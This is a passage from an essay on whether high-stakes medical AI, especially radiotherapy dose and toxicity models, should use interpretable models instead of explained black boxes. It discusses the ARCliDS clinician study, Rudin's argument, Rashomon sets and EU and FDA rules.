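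The most relevant experiment is in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025). Physicians and residents from two US institutions reviewed past patients' cases as they stood partway through treatment and chose the dose for each remaining fraction. Nine of them each assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight each assessed nine patients with liver cancer, which gave 144 evaluations.

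They made each decision twice, first with the scans, the dose distribution and the dose–volume histogram, and then with the addition of a recommendation from ARCliDS, a program trained on data from earlier patients. The recommendation came with a chart of the predicted chances of tumour control and side effects at each dose, estimates of uncertainty, and plots comparing the patient with others.

After seeing the AI's recommendation, the doctors changed 57% of their lung cancer decisions and 47% of their liver cancer decisions. About three-quarters of the lung changes raised the predicted chances of both tumour control and side effects, while about three-quarters of the liver changes lowered both. Doctors generally made larger changes when their first choice was further from the recommendation, with correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. Some of that correlation could arise without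 any influence from the AI, because the size of the change and the distance from the recommendation are both measured from the same first decision. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice.

Doctors' trust scores sometimes did not match their decisions at all. One doctor gave the lung recommendations the maximum trust score for all eight patients and did not change a single dose. Another also changed no lung doses, and wrote that several high-quality trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose. The same doctor lowered a liver patient's dose from 7 to 4 Gy per fraction, close to the 4.2 Gy that ARCliDS recommended. Clinicians should weigh advice against other evidence in this way, and a trust score does not measure whether they do.

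The doctors also agreed with one another more after seeing the recommendations, though agreement was still low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for individual doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver. Agreement would also rise if doctors all followed the same wrong advice.

Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment could not measure whether the changes were improvements. Niraula and colleagues instead scored each decision as

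$$\text{TCP} \times (1 - \text{NTCP})$$

where TCP is the tumour control probability. A dose with a 70% chance of controlling the tumour and a 20% chance of side effects scores 0.56. The average score rose by only 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver, and for lung the median change was slightly negative. The probabilities also came from ARCliDS itself, so a doctor who followed a bad recommendation based on a wrong prediction could still score well.

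Niraula and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, but the experiment could hardly have found any without a known right answer. It also can't show what the explanations contributed, because the charts and the recommendation appeared together. The researchers call for a prospective study, citing McIntosh and colleagues' finding that oncologists chose an algorithm's plans less often when real treatment depended on the choice.

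None of these studies gave radiotherapy staff a contour, plan or risk prediction known to be wrong and tested whether an explanation helped them notice. Organ contours would be a practical place to start, because experts can agree beforehand on which ones are wrong. A department could insert known errors into past cases and randomly assign reviewers to see the contours alone, with a heatmap, or with an uncertainty map. It could then count the errors they caught, the correct contours they changed, and the minutes they spent. Toxicity models would be harder to test, because no individual patient's true risk is known. Researchers could instead plant a fault in the model, such as a rule that lung disease lowers the risk of pneumonitis, and see which reviewers find it.

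## The argument for using only interpretable models in high-stakes medicine

Clinicians often miss a model's errors even when they see an explanation, so some researchers want hospitals to avoid models that need one. The best-known argument for this is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, whose full title continues "and Use Interpretable Models Instead". Rudin does not number the premises, but the argument depends on three:

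1. An explanation simpler than the black box is wrong about it somewhere.
2. For most high-stakes decisions, there is a readable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
3. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to review its basis.

If all three are true, a hospital that chooses an interpretable model loses little accuracy and gains a model its staff can review. Rudin proposes a milder rule than the title suggests, which would prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin has worked on many such decisions in healthcare, criminal justice and energy without finding one that needs a black box, but accepts that some may.

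### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

The reasoning behind the first premise is that an explanation matching the black box completely would be the same function, so the hospital could use the explanation and discard the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the black box for some patients. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the clinician does not know which patients those are.

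Even an explanation that reproduces nearly every prediction can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, a planner could wrongly conclude that a network uses V20 when it uses only the mean lung dose, which is correlated with V20.

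The first premise holds for explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's formula, but not for every post hoc explanation. Anyone can confirm the counterfactual "With a V30 of 20%, the output would be 25%" by running the model. It is incomplete because it covers only one case, but it is exactly right about that case. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they make no sense. In one example, almost the same heatmap serves as evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky and as evidence that it shows a flute.

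### Useful approximations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that a method like LIME only rationalises a black box because LIME's formula works in a completely different way from the black box and sometimes gives different predictions. He replies that scientists often explain things with idealised models they know to be false, and people still gain real understanding from them. A conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, applies this reply to LIME, which leaves out unimportant features and highlights the main causal patterns behind an output.

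Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but asks which falsehoods are harmless. Dutch modellers of nitrogen pollution simplified their computation by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 km. As a result, their model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and they later removed the assumption. Physicists still use the ideal gas law, even though it rests on the false assumption that gas particles do not interact.

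One influential answer in the philosophy of science is that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for a gas by writing out the terms that the ideal gas law omits:

$$\frac{pV}{nRT} = 1 + \frac{B}{v} + \frac{C}{v^2} + \dots$$

Here *p*, *V*, *n* and *T* are the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of the gas, *R* is a constant, and *v* is the volume per mole. *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. At low pressure *v* is large, so the other terms are close to zero and leaving them out makes little difference.

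The invented model of lung toxicity that illustrated LIME has a similar form. Let *H* be 1 for a high lung dose and *D* be 1 for chronic lung disease, with both 0 otherwise. The predicted risk in per cent is then

$$10 + 10H + 5D + 15HD$$

An explanation that drops the last term is exactly right for patients with one risk factor or neither. For patients with both, who have the highest risk, it is seriously misleading because it gives 25% instead of 40%.

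Sullivan concludes that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations, and suggests ways to improve them. She also cites Slack and colleagues, who produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature. A physicist knows when the gas law breaks down, but a clinician usually has no equivalent guide for a SHAP plot.

Oh replies to Rudin that a readable model also only approximates the disease, so people who accept that imperfect fit should also accept an explanation that fits a model imperfectly. The comparison is partly fair. Hospitals can measure how far either kind of model departs from their patients' outcomes, but explaining a black box adds a second source of error, the mismatch between the explanation and the model, which most studies of cancer imaging do not measure.

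Oh's main example is Klein and colleagues' study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but explanations of the best network highlighted other cells and nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. This distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index.

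*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind show only which variables a model associates with its outputs, and that researchers often present them as facts about the world. Klein and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they measured the tissue itself.

The first premise is therefore a good reason to distrust untested explanations. It does not rule out black boxes, because a hospital could use one without any explanation. Rudin's conclusion depends on the other two premises.

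### Rashomon sets

In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set is the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one on the same data:

$$R = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where 𝓕 is the set of all models under consideration and ε is the loss of accuracy that the developer will tolerate.

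Rudin argues that an accurate interpretable model should often exist. When data come from a limited number of patients, many different models fit them about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simple function can approximate closely, and that function probably fits the data about as well. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

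Radiotherapy datasets are usually small, which strengthens this argument. In the study of blood toxicity in cervical cancer, for example, the confidence interval for the network's AUC was so wide that many quite different models could score within it.

However, the argument shows only that a readable model is likely to exist, and Rudin presents it as a theory. Even an enormous set of equally accurate image networks may contain none that a person can read. The models in a set can also disagree about individual patients, as the two Dutch formulas for dysphagia did. Rudin considers it an advantage to have several good models, because experts can choose the one they find easiest to interpret. But a patient's predicted risk then depends partly on that choice, and the model that is easiest to interpret may be wrong about that patient.

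Finding the readable model can also be difficult. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, searches for a short list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved one for criminal records from Florida in under a minute. Its list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

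Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They argue that requiring it can never improve accuracy and may reduce it. If 𝓘 is the set of explainable models, then

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{I}} \text{accuracy}(f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{accuracy}(f)$$

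because 𝓘 is part of 𝓕. This is true, but the two sides may be equal, or nearly equal, as Rudin expects. The inequality also compares the best models that could exist. A hospital has to choose among models that developers have actually trained, often on a few hundred patients. With so little data, a constraint such as "the risk never falls as the dose rises" can make a trained model more accurate by stopping it from learning noise.

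### Accuracy on tables of patient data

The best-known comparison in radiotherapy dates from 2018, when Deist and colleagues tested several types of model on outcomes and side effects after radiotherapy, with or without chemotherapy. As Luo and colleagues report, a logistic regression formula fitted with a method called elastic net did about as well as a random forest. Both did better than a neural network, a support vector machine, a boosting method and a single decision tree. Elastic net adds two penalties to the error during training:

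$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first is the LASSO penalty, which removes weak inputs from the formula. The second helps when inputs are correlated, as doses to neighbouring organs usually are.

This result supports the second premise for only one of the readable models, since the decision tree did worse than the random forest. Luo and colleagues add that the formula did well particularly when the inputs were basic clinical and dose variables, but overall they judge that black boxes generally predict radiotherapy outcomes more accurately. They cite, for example, a support vector machine that was significantly better than a logistic formula at predicting tumour control after high-precision radiotherapy for early lung cancer.

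Other comparisons on tabular data have found small differences. The additive model for pneumonia deaths slightly outperformed a random forest, and the improved regression formula for falls scored within 0.005 of one. Rudin also reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well in a 2018 credit-scoring competition, although the organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation.

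Interpreting a model can help improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models they found were small and easy to interpret.

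*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, and is useful mainly for choosing among such methods. For predicting a quantity, the best were usually explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient develops pneumonitis, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A hospital that wants an interpretable toxicity model should therefore try several kinds.

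Billa and colleagues compare readable models only with one another, so their ranking does not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by giving up black boxes. They cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train, but this matters little for a formula that a clinic might use for years.

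Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, support Rudin's position but concede that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. For gene activity tables, which can have thousands of columns, they favour models that group genes by biological pathway and learn a weight for each group. One such model predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as a random forest and used far fewer inputs. A biologist can tell from the weights which pathways matter, but not how the genes within a pathway combine.

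The second premise is plausible for the tables that most toxicity models use, which contain perhaps a few dozen clinical and dose variables. A vendor selling a black-box model for such data should have to show that the model predicts better than a well-fitted formula.

### Accuracy on images and dose maps

A regression formula needs inputs that are individually meaningful, which single voxels of a CT scan are not. Luo and colleagues describe neural networks that use the three-dimensional dose plan to predict side effects after liver radiotherapy. When missed cases were kept to a minimum, the networks raised roughly half as many false alarms as predictions from dose–volume histograms. Part of this advantage may come from the data, because a histogram omits where in the organ the dose falls. An interpretable formula with separate doses for different parts of the liver might recover some of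 the advantage, but its developers would have to know which parts to include.

For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes that developers built them from. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary photographs, such as pictures of birds.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, examines a network by Barnett and colleagues that judges whether a breast lesion is malignant by comparing it with prototypes. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the image. The network's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote considers it unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, or whether the prototypes reduce clinicians' errors.

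Grote distinguishes strongly interpretable models, such as regression formulas and decision trees, from moderately interpretable ones, which combine a deep network with readable components. He doubts that strongly interpretable models can match the best networks on images, and defends the moderately interpretable ones. But a doctor can read only the last step of a prototype network. For images, the second premise is convincing only if such partly readable models count as interpretable. There is little evidence that a model readable from scan to output could match a good contouring network.

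### What a responsible clinician needs to review

In radiotherapy, the third premise concerns the oncologist, who has final responsibility for the plan. Rudin gives two practical reasons why the oncologist should be able to see how a model works.

One reason to use only interpretable models is that people often have relevant information that the model does not use. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and a judge who is unaware of this cannot allow for it. An oncologist can see that the pneumonitis formula has no term for existing lung disease, and can treat its prediction as too low for a patient with severe emphysema. A neural network that uses the CT scan may already account for the emphysema, but the oncologist cannot tell, so might count it twice or not at all.

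The other is that staff make mistakes when they enter data. If each of 130 items has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

It is about 3% for the three inputs of the pneumonitis formula. This is an argument for short models more than for readable ones, and it does not apply to a network that takes its inputs directly from the planning system.

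The "basis" of a decision can mean different things. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue that a good explanation lets a particular audience draw the conclusions it needs for its purpose. They cite a tool by Sendak and colleagues for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians did not want the tool to interpret the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know which inputs it used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Rudin's argument requires access to the reasoning behind an output, but evidence that the tool worked was more useful to these clinicians.

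### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence that a model works can be enough to justify using it. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, including lithium for mood disorders, because trials have shown that the drugs help. London would test a model in the same way, preferably in randomised trials, and accept a black box that passes. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could lead to more deaths.

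London also warns that a convincing theory can be wrong. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he describes how surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Doctors could place the same confidence in a readable model if its terms fit what they already believe.

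Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar position but ask for more than good results. According to Grote's summary of their 2021 paper, a clinician is justified in believing a model's output if the method that produced it is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that doctors are already responsible for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

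Grote accepts that models need clinical testing but thinks the comparison with drugs fails. A drug that works in a well-designed trial will often work elsewhere, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the scanner or the patients differ. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the images unusable. Average accuracy also does not show whether a model is right about a particular patient, and London's approach leaves the doctor with little to do except defer to the model.

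He finds the account by Durán and Jongsma too vague to apply. They do not specify how much testing is enough, and their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one. By that standard, a model slightly better than a very poor one would count as reliable.

Grote is almost as critical of post hoc explanation, because heatmaps reveal little about a model's overall behavior and show clinicians where to look but not what to see there. He prefers interpretable models because he expects them to be more stable across hospitals, and he would accept some loss of accuracy for that. He acknowledges that the benefit still needs to be demonstrated, and that it is unclear whether an attention map built into a network is more faithful than one added afterwards.

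Blackman and Veerapen reply to Grote that a failure at a new hospital is a problem with the training data, which developers can disclose without explaining any of the model's outputs. The chest-contouring model that failed on patients with compressed abdomens is a good example, because nobody needed to examine the network to find the cause.

They also argue that explanations are unnecessary whatever the clinician knows, because a clinician with other evidence can weigh the black box's output against it, and one without any could not judge an explanation anyway. This overlooks people who know enough to recognise a bad reason but not enough to make the prediction themselves. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule could probably not have predicted deaths as accurately as the neural networks, but they knew why patients with asthma seemed to do well.

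Blackman and Veerapen's comparison with clinical guidelines has a similar weakness. They call guidelines black boxes because about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a guideline's text specifies when its advice applies. An oncologist who reads "keep V20 below 30%" can see exactly which factors the rule uses, even if the evidence behind it is poor.

Responsibility need not rest only with the clinician. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that developers can be held responsible for how an opaque system processes information, and notes that even science done entirely by humans leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions. Rudin is concerned that companies often profit from a model without being answerable for individual predictions. If vendors had to answer for errors in those predictions, the third premise would apply less strongly to the oncologist,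 who would still have to approve the plan.

The strength of the third premise also depends on what else the oncologist can review. It matters little for organ contours, which the oncologist can check against the scan, and most for toxicity predictions, where interpretable models are also most competitive on accuracy. The difficult cases are toxicity networks that take images or dose maps as input, because their outputs are hard to check and a hospital that insists on an interpretable model may have to accept worse predictions.

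### What the law requires

Neither European nor US law requires hospitals to use interpretable models. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits and decide to disregard its output. A black-box model can meet both requirements if it comes with suitable instructions, test results and tools for interpretation.

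Medical software is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act if an independent body must assess it before sale. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for such software to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices as such. A patient whose oncologist used a contouring or planning tool would therefore not normally have this right. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It need not describe how the model computed its output.

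The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Rudin notes that the GDPR calls for an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate or faithful. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make clinical decisions alone, but not those that support a clinician.

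In the United States, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic or methods, its data and its validation.

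A black box that fails this condition is still legal, but it is subject to regulation as a device. The FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective, which is close to what London recommends. Software that analyses medical images fails another of the four conditions, so a contouring program is a device however interpretable it is.

Rudin has also proposed a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Radiotherapy researchers have already compared a neural network that predicts late dysphagia with the Dutch formula. A hospital could ask a vendor for the same kind of comparison before buying a toxicity model.
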